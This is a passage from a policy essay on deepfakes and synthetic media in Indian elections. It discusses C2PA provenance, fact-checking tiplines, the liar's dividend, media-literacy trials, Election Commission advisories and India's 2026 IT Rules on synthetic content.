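2. **Signing.** The camera computes a hash, a short string that would come out differently if anyone altered the picture. It signs the hash and the record with a secret key, and a certificate links the key to the signer.
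3. **Editing.** The photographer crops the picture in a program that also supports the standard. The program adds a signed entry about the crop and keeps the camera's entry as the source.
4. **Checking.** A reader's software recomputes the hash, checks the signatures against a list of trusted certificates and displays the history. If somebody has changed the picture without recording it, the hash won't match.

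This makes tampering visible but does not stop anyone from removing the record. Messaging apps often discard attached data when they compress an image, and a screenshot creates a new file without it. A forger can also use a tool that never adds a record, such as a downloaded model with that feature switched off. Either way, the resulting file has no history, and neither do most genuine photographs. A missing record will therefore mean little until most phones and apps support the standard.

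A valid record shows who vouches for a file, but not whether the caption is true. A photographer could also use a C2PA camera to photograph a deepfake on a screen, and the photo would still have a valid record.

WITNESS recommends open standards such as C2PA, along with invisible watermarks or fingerprints, which can survive some of the processing that removes metadata. It wants developers, platforms and the people who deploy AI tools to share responsibility for keeping these signals attached. Under its proposal, a platform would not be liable for a missing signal if the tool that made the file had never attached one. That seems fair to platforms, but the system would not cover the most determined forgers.

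The labels that Indian law now requires on AI content also do nothing about shallowfakes, which are misleading media made without AI. Fact-checkers told the news site Context that most of the false pictures and videos posted during the 2024 campaign involved no AI. Lin and colleagues warn that labels could make shallowfakes more of a problem, because users may assume that anything without a label is trustworthy. If they do, labelling a harmless AI-generated greeting would make an unlabelled, misleadingly cut clip of Amit Shah look more genuine.

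### The Munich accord

Batra writes that provenance was "first popularised" in February 2024, when 20 technology companies signed an accord at the Munich Security Conference, although C2PA was three years old by then. The signatories included Microsoft, Google, Meta, OpenAI, TikTok, X and ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company. They promised to develop tools such as watermarks and provenance records, to look for and respond to deceptive AI content about elections on their services, and to support public awareness. The accord was voluntary and set no penalties. A month later, Naduvath wrote that technology companies were loath to regulate themselves, "their recent pledge notwithstanding".

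The companies have since done some of what they promised. In May 2024, OpenAI joined C2PA's steering committee and TikTok began to label uploads whose C2PA records showed that they were AI-made. Meta also introduced labels, but it put "Made with AI" on genuine photographs that people had lightly retouched, and changed the wording to "AI info" in July. ElevenLabs banned a series of users whom an Indian verification service had reported. But X's owner, Elon Musk, shared the Harris parody five months after X signed the accord, without telling viewers it was a parody. The accord gave the other signatories no way to act on this.

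### The Deepfakes Analysis Unit

The Deepfakes Analysis Unit, which reported the ElevenLabs users, is part of the Misinformation Combat Alliance, an Indian fact-checking body. The unit runs a WhatsApp tipline with Meta. The tipline opened to the public on 25 March 2024, according to *MCA's WhatsApp tipline trusted to combat AI-generated misinformation*, less than a month before voting began. In *Year of elections*, the unit's head, Pamposh Raina, describes how it works.

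A bot guides users through submitting a suspicious audio or video file to the tipline and offers short videos in English, Hindi, Tamil and Telugu on how to recognise synthetic media. Staff review the file and, if they suspect AI, run it through several detection tools. When at least three tools indicate manipulation, the unit sends the file to outside forensic experts. It publishes a report on its website and sends it to the user, adding any relevant checks from 12 partner media organisations.

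This is a sensible way to use unreliable detectors. People submit files they already doubt, so false alarms are less of a problem than in a scan of everything, and experts review the tools' findings. It also gives the public free access to commercial tools that, as Naduvath notes, ordinary citizens often can't afford. But agreement among three tools is weaker evidence than it seems if they have similar training data. The rule could also miss a fake from a new generator, because few tools would recognise it. People who fully believe a fake also have no reason to submit it.

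The unit operated on a small scale. Raina reports "hundreds" of unique audio and video files in the first few months, in a country with 969 million registered voters. She gives no turnaround time, but a process that involves outside experts is unlikely to finish within an hour or two. That may be too slow to counter a fake announcement on the eve of voting that a candidate has withdrawn.

Raina's account adds evidence on video and audio to the study of WhatsApp images in Uttar Pradesh. The unit saw few full deepfakes during the election, but more videos with synthetic audio tracks, and many clips that combined an AI voice with crudely edited pictures. She says that detection tools have trouble identifying AI speech mixed with music or background noise.

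### The liar's dividend

Public awareness of deepfakes can help liars as well as voters. Once people know that anyone can fake a recording, a politician can dismiss a genuine one as fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this benefit the liar's dividend.

Batra gives an example from August 2024, when Donald Trump and far-right influencers claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to fake the size of a crowd at her Detroit rally. Democrats responded with videos, and Batra writes that media reports offered satellite imagery in support. The evidence was unusually good because thousands of people had attended the rally and many had filmed it.

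A leaked phone call has no outside witnesses who can confirm what was said. In 2023 Palanivel Thiaga Rajan, then finance minister of Tamil Nadu, said that two audio clips in which he seemed to accuse his own party's leaders of corruption were fabricated. Analysts consulted by the news site Rest of World judged one clip authentic but could not determine whether the other was. Unreliable audio detectors therefore help people who deny genuine recordings as well as people who make fake ones.

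Experiments provide evidence that the liar's dividend exists. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno showed more than 15,000 American adults reports of real political scandals, followed by hypothetical responses from the politicians. False claims of misinformation raised support for the politician when participants had read about the scandal, but mostly did not when they had watched it on video. The experiments took place before realistic AI video was widely available, so video may now offer less protection against such claims.

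### Literacy proposals and trials

Batra's proposals include simple guides, such as a Microsoft primer with a checklist, a short detection quiz and advice for voters and campaigners. He also wants popular public figures to work with non-partisan media, and he suggests games that teach people about deepfakes. He takes the arrival of university courses on disinformation as a sign that Indian society is "slowly but surely catching up". Naduvath points to Singapore, where the National Library Board runs a national media literacy campaign. Neither author gives evidence that any of these measures improved people's judgement.

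Like detectors, checklists of visual flaws become less useful as generators improve and the flaws disappear. Raina tells people to look for blurred lips and altered teeth. That may have worked in 2024, but reviewers in a study by Liang and colleagues did little better than chance on clips from the newest generators. Advice to check who posted something and whether a reliable source has confirmed it should last longer.

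To judge whether training works, a researcher has to test people on true items as well as false ones. If belief in both falls equally, people have become more distrustful without getting better at telling them apart.

Two experiments in Bihar, a poor state in northern India, gave different results. Around the 2019 election, Sumitra Badrinathan tested an hour of in-person training with 1,224 people, using staff who demonstrated reverse image search and a fact-checking website. On average, the training did not help people identify misinformation, and supporters of the ruling BJP became worse at it when a false story suited their party. Badrinathan then joined Priyadarshi Amar, Simon Chauchard and Florian Sichart in a trial with about 13,500 school students in 583 villages, published in 2025. Students who took a four-month course, mostly about health misinformation, became better at telling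 true information from false. The improvement was still present four months later and extended to political stories, and the students' parents improved too.

Those courses were not about deepfakes. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow tested warnings about deepfakes in two American survey experiments, published in 2022. The warnings made participants more likely to think that genuine videos were fake, and did not help them spot manipulated ones. A primer or a celebrity message is closer to these warnings than to four months of lessons, so the cheapest of Batra's proposals could well increase the liar's dividend. The evidence for the Bihar school course is much better, but most of its students were too young to vote.

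## Platform liability and government rules

The legal powers Batra discusses existed before the 2024 election, and campaigners wanted the authorities to use them. Batra cites two joint letters published by the Software Freedom Law Center, India, a digital rights group. One asked platforms to deal with deepfakes if they wanted to keep their protection from liability. The other asked the Election Commission of India (ECI), the constitutional body that runs elections, to use its powers under Article 324 of the Constitution.

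### Safe harbour and Article 324

Section 79 of the Information Technology Act, 2000 gives platforms a safe harbour, or exemption from liability for what their users post. If somebody posts a defamatory deepfake on Facebook, the victim can sue that person but usually not Meta. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Intermediary Guidelines* explains that the exemption is conditional. To keep it, a platform must follow due diligence rules written by the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) and remove unlawful content once it has "actual knowledge" of it. In *Shreya Singhal* (2015), the Supreme Court read "actual knowledge" to mean a court order or a government notice. A platform that loses safe harbour is not automatically guilty, but a court can then consider whether it broke the law by hosting the post.

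MeitY can therefore impose new duties on platforms by changing the conditions for safe harbour, without a new Act of Parliament.

Article 324 puts the ECI in charge of the conduct of elections. The Supreme Court held in 1977 that the ECI can use Article 324 where no law applies but must obey valid laws where they exist, so Batra's claim that it gives the ECI "absolute power" is too strong. The law largely didn't cover deepfakes in 2024, so the ECI could act against parties and candidates over them, though it has much less power over anonymous accounts.

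### The advisories of 2023 and 2024

Instead, MeitY used advisories, which are letters setting out what it expects of platforms. In November 2023 it told platforms to take down deepfakes within 24 hours of a report, according to Batra. The 2021 rules already set that limit for complaints about impersonation, so the advisory mostly repeated an existing duty.

In its advisory of 1 March 2024, MeitY went much further and told platforms to get its permission before releasing AI tools that it considered unreliable. The advisory followed a complaint from a user on X about the answer Google's Gemini gave when asked whether Modi was a fascist. A junior technology minister had replied that the answer violated the IT Rules but, as Waghre notes, had not specified how. Technology companies objected to the advisory, MeitY issued a clarification within days, and two weeks later a revised advisory dropped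 the permission requirement.

Batra calls such measures reactive because the government responded to a single embarrassing answer just before an election and then retreated under pressure. He argues that these non-binding advisories create mistrust between the government and companies. A company could not tell whether it had to comply, or whether the demand would still stand a month later. The March advisory would also have done little for voters, because it dealt with what chatbots say and the fakes that caused controversy that spring were edited clips of politicians.

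### Batra's proposals

Batra sets out three groups of goals for Indian regulation. The strategic goals are for India to avoid becoming a mere supplier of resources to American and Chinese AI firms or having to follow rules written in Europe, and to move towards responsive regulation. The tactical goals are to let regulators set different thresholds for different sectors and to divide liability among consumers, suppliers and intermediaries according to their roles. The technical goals are to understand how AI systems work, including who owns the data and what biases the systems have, and to develop standards, safety benchmarks and audits that regulators can revise.

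These goals are for AI in general, and Batra does not say what duties each role would have in an election. For a cloned voice, the supplier would be the company whose software made the clone, and it might have to check that the speaker consented. The intermediary would be the platform. The party that made the clip would have to count as a consumer because it uses the software, although it is the most culpable of the three. A workable law would need to distinguish people who make a fake from those who receive it.

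The legal scholars Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite introduced responsive regulation in a 1992 book. The regulator starts with persuasion and moves to heavier penalties only if the regulated party doesn't comply. Batra contrasts this with a risk-based approach, in which the regulator concentrates on the uses of AI likely to do the most harm. The two are compatible, since a regulator can use risk to choose its cases and past conduct to decide how harshly to treat them. Batra's diagram of responsive regulation comes from a European body that deals with undeclared work, a field where inspectors have years to get an employer to comply.

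Suppose a party posts an unlabelled recording in which a clone of a rival's voice admits to taking a bribe. Batra gives no such example, but under existing Indian powers the ladder could look like this:

1. Before the campaign, the ECI explains the labelling rule and asks each party to name somebody responsible for its accounts.
2. When the clip appears, the ECI tells the party to remove it within three hours. If the party does so and shows that it was misled by a supporter, the matter ends.
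3. If the party refuses or does it again, the ECI publishes a formal finding and orders a correction on the same account.
4. After further violations, the ECI bars the leaders responsible from campaigning for a few days. It did this to Yogi Adityanath and others over speeches in 2019.
5. For persistent defiance, the ECI suspends its recognition of the party, which can cost the party its reserved election symbol. Police can also prosecute anyone who knowingly made or published the fake.

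The ladder suits parties, which contest many elections and have something to lose. It would work badly in the last days of a campaign, because voting could be over before the ECI reached the third step. The ECI could start higher on the ladder in the final 48 hours, when Indian law already restricts campaigning. An anonymous account can disappear after the first warning, so the ECI would need the platform's help.

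In February 2024, 15 organisations and more than 200 people asked India's political parties to promise not to make deceptive synthetic media. Waghre reports that no party made this promise.

### Should rules target intent?

Naduvath wants policies that concentrate on "unravelling intent rather than clampdowns on algorithms", and Batra recommends the same in very similar words. Batra argues that AI has amplified old crimes without creating new ones, so the law should look at what a person meant to do. Naduvath adds that American states that restricted AI in campaigns lacked the means to detect and punish violations, and that their restrictions could hold back innovation.

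The argument for looking at intent is that the same software can dub a candidate's speech into Tamil with the candidate's consent or forge a confession, so a rule against the software would stop both. Rules on deepfakes can also restrict satire. California's governor signed three laws on election deepfakes, which Batra offers as a possible example for India. In October 2024, a federal judge blocked most of one of them after the maker of the Kamala Harris parody sued. That law exempted satire only if it carried a disclosure, a requirement the judge thought was a heavy burden on free speech.

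The main difficulty is that a platform can see what was shared and by which account, but not why. Someone who shares a fake may believe it. If a loyal supporter forwards a fake video of their candidate withdrawing, other supporters may stay home even if the sender didn't mean to deceive them. People who do mean to deceive can say they were joking.

Defenders of an intent test can reply that courts often infer intent from conduct. A forged news logo, a false claim that the audio was leaked, or publication on the eve of voting would all be evidence. Indian election law already works this way. A court can void a candidate's election over a false statement about a rival's character, but only if whoever published it believed it false or did not believe it true. That test is suitable for a trial after the vote, but not for a moderator who has three hours to decide.

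Officials can also misjudge intent, or let their political loyalties decide how they judge it. In May 2024, Kolkata police threatened people who shared an AI video of Mamata Banerjee, then chief minister of West Bengal, dancing, and called it "offensive, malicious, and inciting". Prime Minister Narendra Modi said a similar video of himself was a delight. A rule that depends on malice would have given the police more scope to make such threats.

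It would be better to base punishment on intent, and labels and removal on the content itself. Singapore's law on online falsehoods, which Naduvath mentions as a model, does something like this. A minister can order a person to post a correction even if they didn't know the statement was false, but the criminal offence requires that they knew or had reason to believe it was. However, ministers initially decide what is false, which is a serious weakness when the statement is about the government.

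Naduvath's contrast with "algorithms" also leaves out the systems that recommend posts, which he argues elsewhere in the article could help tailored propaganda reach its targets. A platform could limit how fast unverified clips spread in the last days of a campaign without judging anyone's motive.

### The ECI's three advisories

The ECI acted during the 2024 election after petitioners went to the Delhi High Court, which asked it to consider their concerns about deepfakes. Waghre describes three advisories to political parties:

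- **May 2024:** Parties must remove unlawful synthetic content within three hours of being notified, and identify and warn those responsible. The ECI did not say who would notify them or how.
- **January 2025:** Parties must label synthetic content in their campaigns.
- **October 2025:** Labels must cover at least 10% of the visible display, and a caption or the file's metadata must name whoever made the content. Parties need a person's consent to use their likeness or voice, and must keep records that the ECI can inspect.

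The advisories became more specific, but the ECI doesn't seem to have enforced them against a major party in the clearest test. The night before Maharashtra voted in November 2024, the BJP's official account posted what it said were leaked recordings implicating a rival politician and others in a scam. Two fact-checking organisations found that at least three of the clips appeared to be AI-generated. The first went up at 10:58 p.m., so if the ECI had notified the party by midnight, the three-hour deadline would have passed well before polls opened, although copies would still have circulated on WhatsApp. Waghre found no public evidence that the ECI acted, and the posts were still online in January 2026. He also writes that few, if any, of the divisive AI posts from BJP accounts in 2025 followed the labelling guidance.

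This is a problem for responsive regulation, because warnings only work if parties expect something worse to follow. The ECI's standing has suffered for other reasons too. According to *A Misguided Tech Solution is Putting India's Electoral Integrity at Risk* (Sinha, 2026), the ECI repeatedly overrode two of its own commissioners, who had objected in writing to "unauthorized" and "illegal" handling of voter records. An opposition party may not accept a ruling on a deepfake from a body it already suspects of favouring the government.

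### The 2026 rules

MeitY published draft amendments to the IT Rules in October 2025, two days before the ECI's third advisory. It notified the final version on 10 February 2026, and the rules took effect on 20 February, giving platforms ten days to comply. MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026), dated 26 February, corrected a passage that cited India's code of criminal procedure without the penal code.

The rules apply to "synthetically generated information", which is audio or visual content that a computer has created or altered to appear real. The content must also depict a person or event in a way "likely to be perceived as indistinguishable from a natural person or real-world event", as Mondaq's *India's 2026 IT Rules on Synthetic Media* quotes the definition. The definition doesn't cover text, so comments like those STOIC wrote with OpenAI's models would not need a label. It also doesn't mention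 AI, so a court could perhaps extend it to shallowfakes such as the edited clip of Amit Shah. But the government's examples are deepfakes, cloned voices and other synthetic media, and platforms are likely to look for those.

*The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*, a page on the government-backed information portal Vikaspedia, sets out the main duties.

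- Services that help people make synthetic content must warn users about misuse, take measures against unlawful content, and attach labels and provenance data to the rest.
- Large social media platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, use technical tools to check the answer before publication, and label synthetic content prominently.
- Platforms must remove unlawful content within three hours of a court order or a reasoned notice from an authorised official. The previous limit was 36 hours, as Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* notes.
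- They have two hours to act on a complaint about nudity, sexual content or impersonation.
- They must act against users who break the rules, for example by suspending accounts, and may have to reveal a user's identity where the law requires it.

The government says it aims for an "Open, Safe & Trusted Internet". In its view, synthetic media can mislead users, violate privacy and threaten national integrity, but can also help with education, accessibility and content in Indian languages.

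The rules exclude certain activities done in good faith and without intent to create false records. A day after notification, MeitY also said that AI used for education, clarity or technical changes needs no label if it doesn't misrepresent anything, according to ThePrint's *AI-assisted content for educational purpose, clarity exempt from synthetic labelling* (2026). These exemptions should protect much editing and translation, but whether they cover satire is less clear. An AI video of Keralam's chief minister, V. D. Satheesan, dancing drew millions of views in 2026, and Open Magazine's *Keralam chief minister VD Satheesan Never Danced* (2026) discusses where such a joke becomes impersonation. If the video is realistic enough to meet the definition, a label would do little harm to the joke, but a two-hour takedown after a complaint of impersonation would remove it altogether.

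Despite WITNESS's objections to the draft, the final rules depend on unreliable detectors, because someone who wants to deceive will give a false declaration. The short deadlines also give platforms a reason to remove too much. Under the rules, removing content to comply, even with automated tools, does not put a platform's safe harbour at risk, but wrongly leaving a post up might. If a platform thinks a clip has a 10% chance of being unlawful, and liability would cost it 100 times as much as an unfair removal, its expected loss from leaving the clip up is ten times the cost of removing it. A careful forensic check could reduce that uncertainty, but would often take longer than two hours.

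### Enforcement and court challenges

The state elections of April and May 2026 were the first big test of the new rules. The Observation Post's *The Ballot in the Machine* (2026) says the ECI dealt with over 11,000 social media posts in those elections. One was a video of C. N. Annadurai, a Tamil Nadu chief minister who died in 1969, asking people to vote for a party founded after his death. Another account gives the same figure for West Bengal alone and includes rebuttals, clarifications and police complaints as well as removals. The figure therefore can't be used as a count of deepfakes taken down, and it doesn't show how quickly anyone acted.

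Most of the court disputes are about the government's wider power to remove posts. Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026) distinguishes blocking orders under Section 69A of the IT Act, which must rest on specified grounds, from notices under Section 79 against unlawful content. Officials can send notices through Sahyog, a portal set up by a cybercrime centre in the Home Ministry. The Karnataka High Court rejected X's challenge to Sahyog in September 2025. The comedian Kunal Kamra has gone to the Bombay High Court to challenge both Sahyog and an amendment on content blocking. Benwal (2026), in *Bombay High Court Gives Centre Till July 29 To Respond*, reports that the government had still not replied by mid-July.

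Critics say users often can't find out why a post disappeared. In *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’*, Singh (2026) describes officials using Section 79 to make Meta and X remove posts with little transparency or legal recourse. In November 2026, the Delhi High Court asked for responses to a petition from the legal news site LiveLaw, which wants Instagram to restore two videos about Supreme Court proceedings. The petition also challenges mandatory automated blocking under the IT Rules, according to LiveLaw (2026).

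The youth wing of the opposition Congress party filed a similar challenge on 25 November, alleging that Meta uses the name and photographs of the Congress leader Rahul Gandhi as keywords to block posts (Jha, 2026, *Youth Congress moves Delhi High Court alleging Meta using Rahul Gandhi's name*). Sinha (2026), in *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court*, links the automated takedown mandate to a surge in restrictions on Meta's platforms. If the allegation is true, a system meant to stop unlawful content has been suppressing one side's campaign material, which could distort an election more than the few deepfakes that researchers found in 2024.

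MeitY has since asked platforms to show affected users the takedown notice, the action taken and the alleged violation, according to Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026). This would help people challenge mistakes, but it is another advisory and doesn't cover Section 69A orders.

### How the rules compare with Batra's proposals

| Batra's proposal | India's 2026 rules |
|---|---|
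| Divide liability by role | Close match: AI services, platforms and users have separate duties |
| Develop technical standards and audits | Partial match: provenance data is compulsory |
| Begin with persuasion and increase penalties gradually | Poor match: a platform can put its safe harbour at risk by missing one deadline |
| Vary the rules by sector and tolerance for risk | Poor match: the three-hour limit applies to unlawful content of every kind |
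| Replace reactive, non-binding advisories | Mixed: MeitY consulted on a draft before making binding rules, but still issues advisories |

Labelling and provenance were common proposals by 2024, and the Munich accord's signatories had already promised to work on both, so the similarities don't show that ORF's authors influenced the government.

In March 2026, MeitY proposed to make its advisories binding too. Platforms had previously been able to contest advisories or delay acting on them without consequence, according to ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026). Under the draft, a platform that ignored an advisory could lose its safe harbour. ThePrint's *Meity moots IT rules tweaks to mandate platforms’ compliance with advisories, SOPs* (2026) reports that the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, called this a sweeping power. In August, an official said MeitY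 might notify this part of the draft separately, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026).

The draft would address Batra's complaint that advisories are non-binding, but could worsen the reactive policymaking he also criticises. If such a rule had existed on 1 March 2024, companies that released an AI tool without permission might have lost their safe harbour during the two weeks before MeitY changed its position. A dedicated AI law would let Parliament set limits on the ministry. According to Pattanaik's *From Guidelines to Law* (2026), the government now says India may need one. ORF's most recent publication on the subject is Jainendran's *AI and elections* (October 2026).

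### Warnings about the 2027 state elections

Goa, Gujarat, Himachal Pradesh, Manipur, Punjab, Uttar Pradesh and Uttarakhand are due to elect their assemblies between February and December 2027. In September 2026, the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, warned that AI could manipulate public opinion and interfere with elections (Syed, 2026, *Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman Warns of AI Influencing Elections*). She was speaking about AI in general, not about these states.

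Nanjappa (2026), in *Deepfake threat looms over 2027 assembly polls; agencies flag UP, Punjab, Manipur*, reports that intelligence agencies expect deepfakes to enter politics on a much larger scale and see a heightened risk from "anti-national elements" in Uttar Pradesh, Punjab and Manipur. "Anti-national" is a loose term that Indian politicians also use for domestic critics. An unnamed Intelligence Bureau official predicted that AI videos of top politicians would be the preferred method, and that people would exploit anger over the ECI's revision of the voter rolls. If the official is right, the ECI will have to rule on fakes about a dispute to which it is a party.
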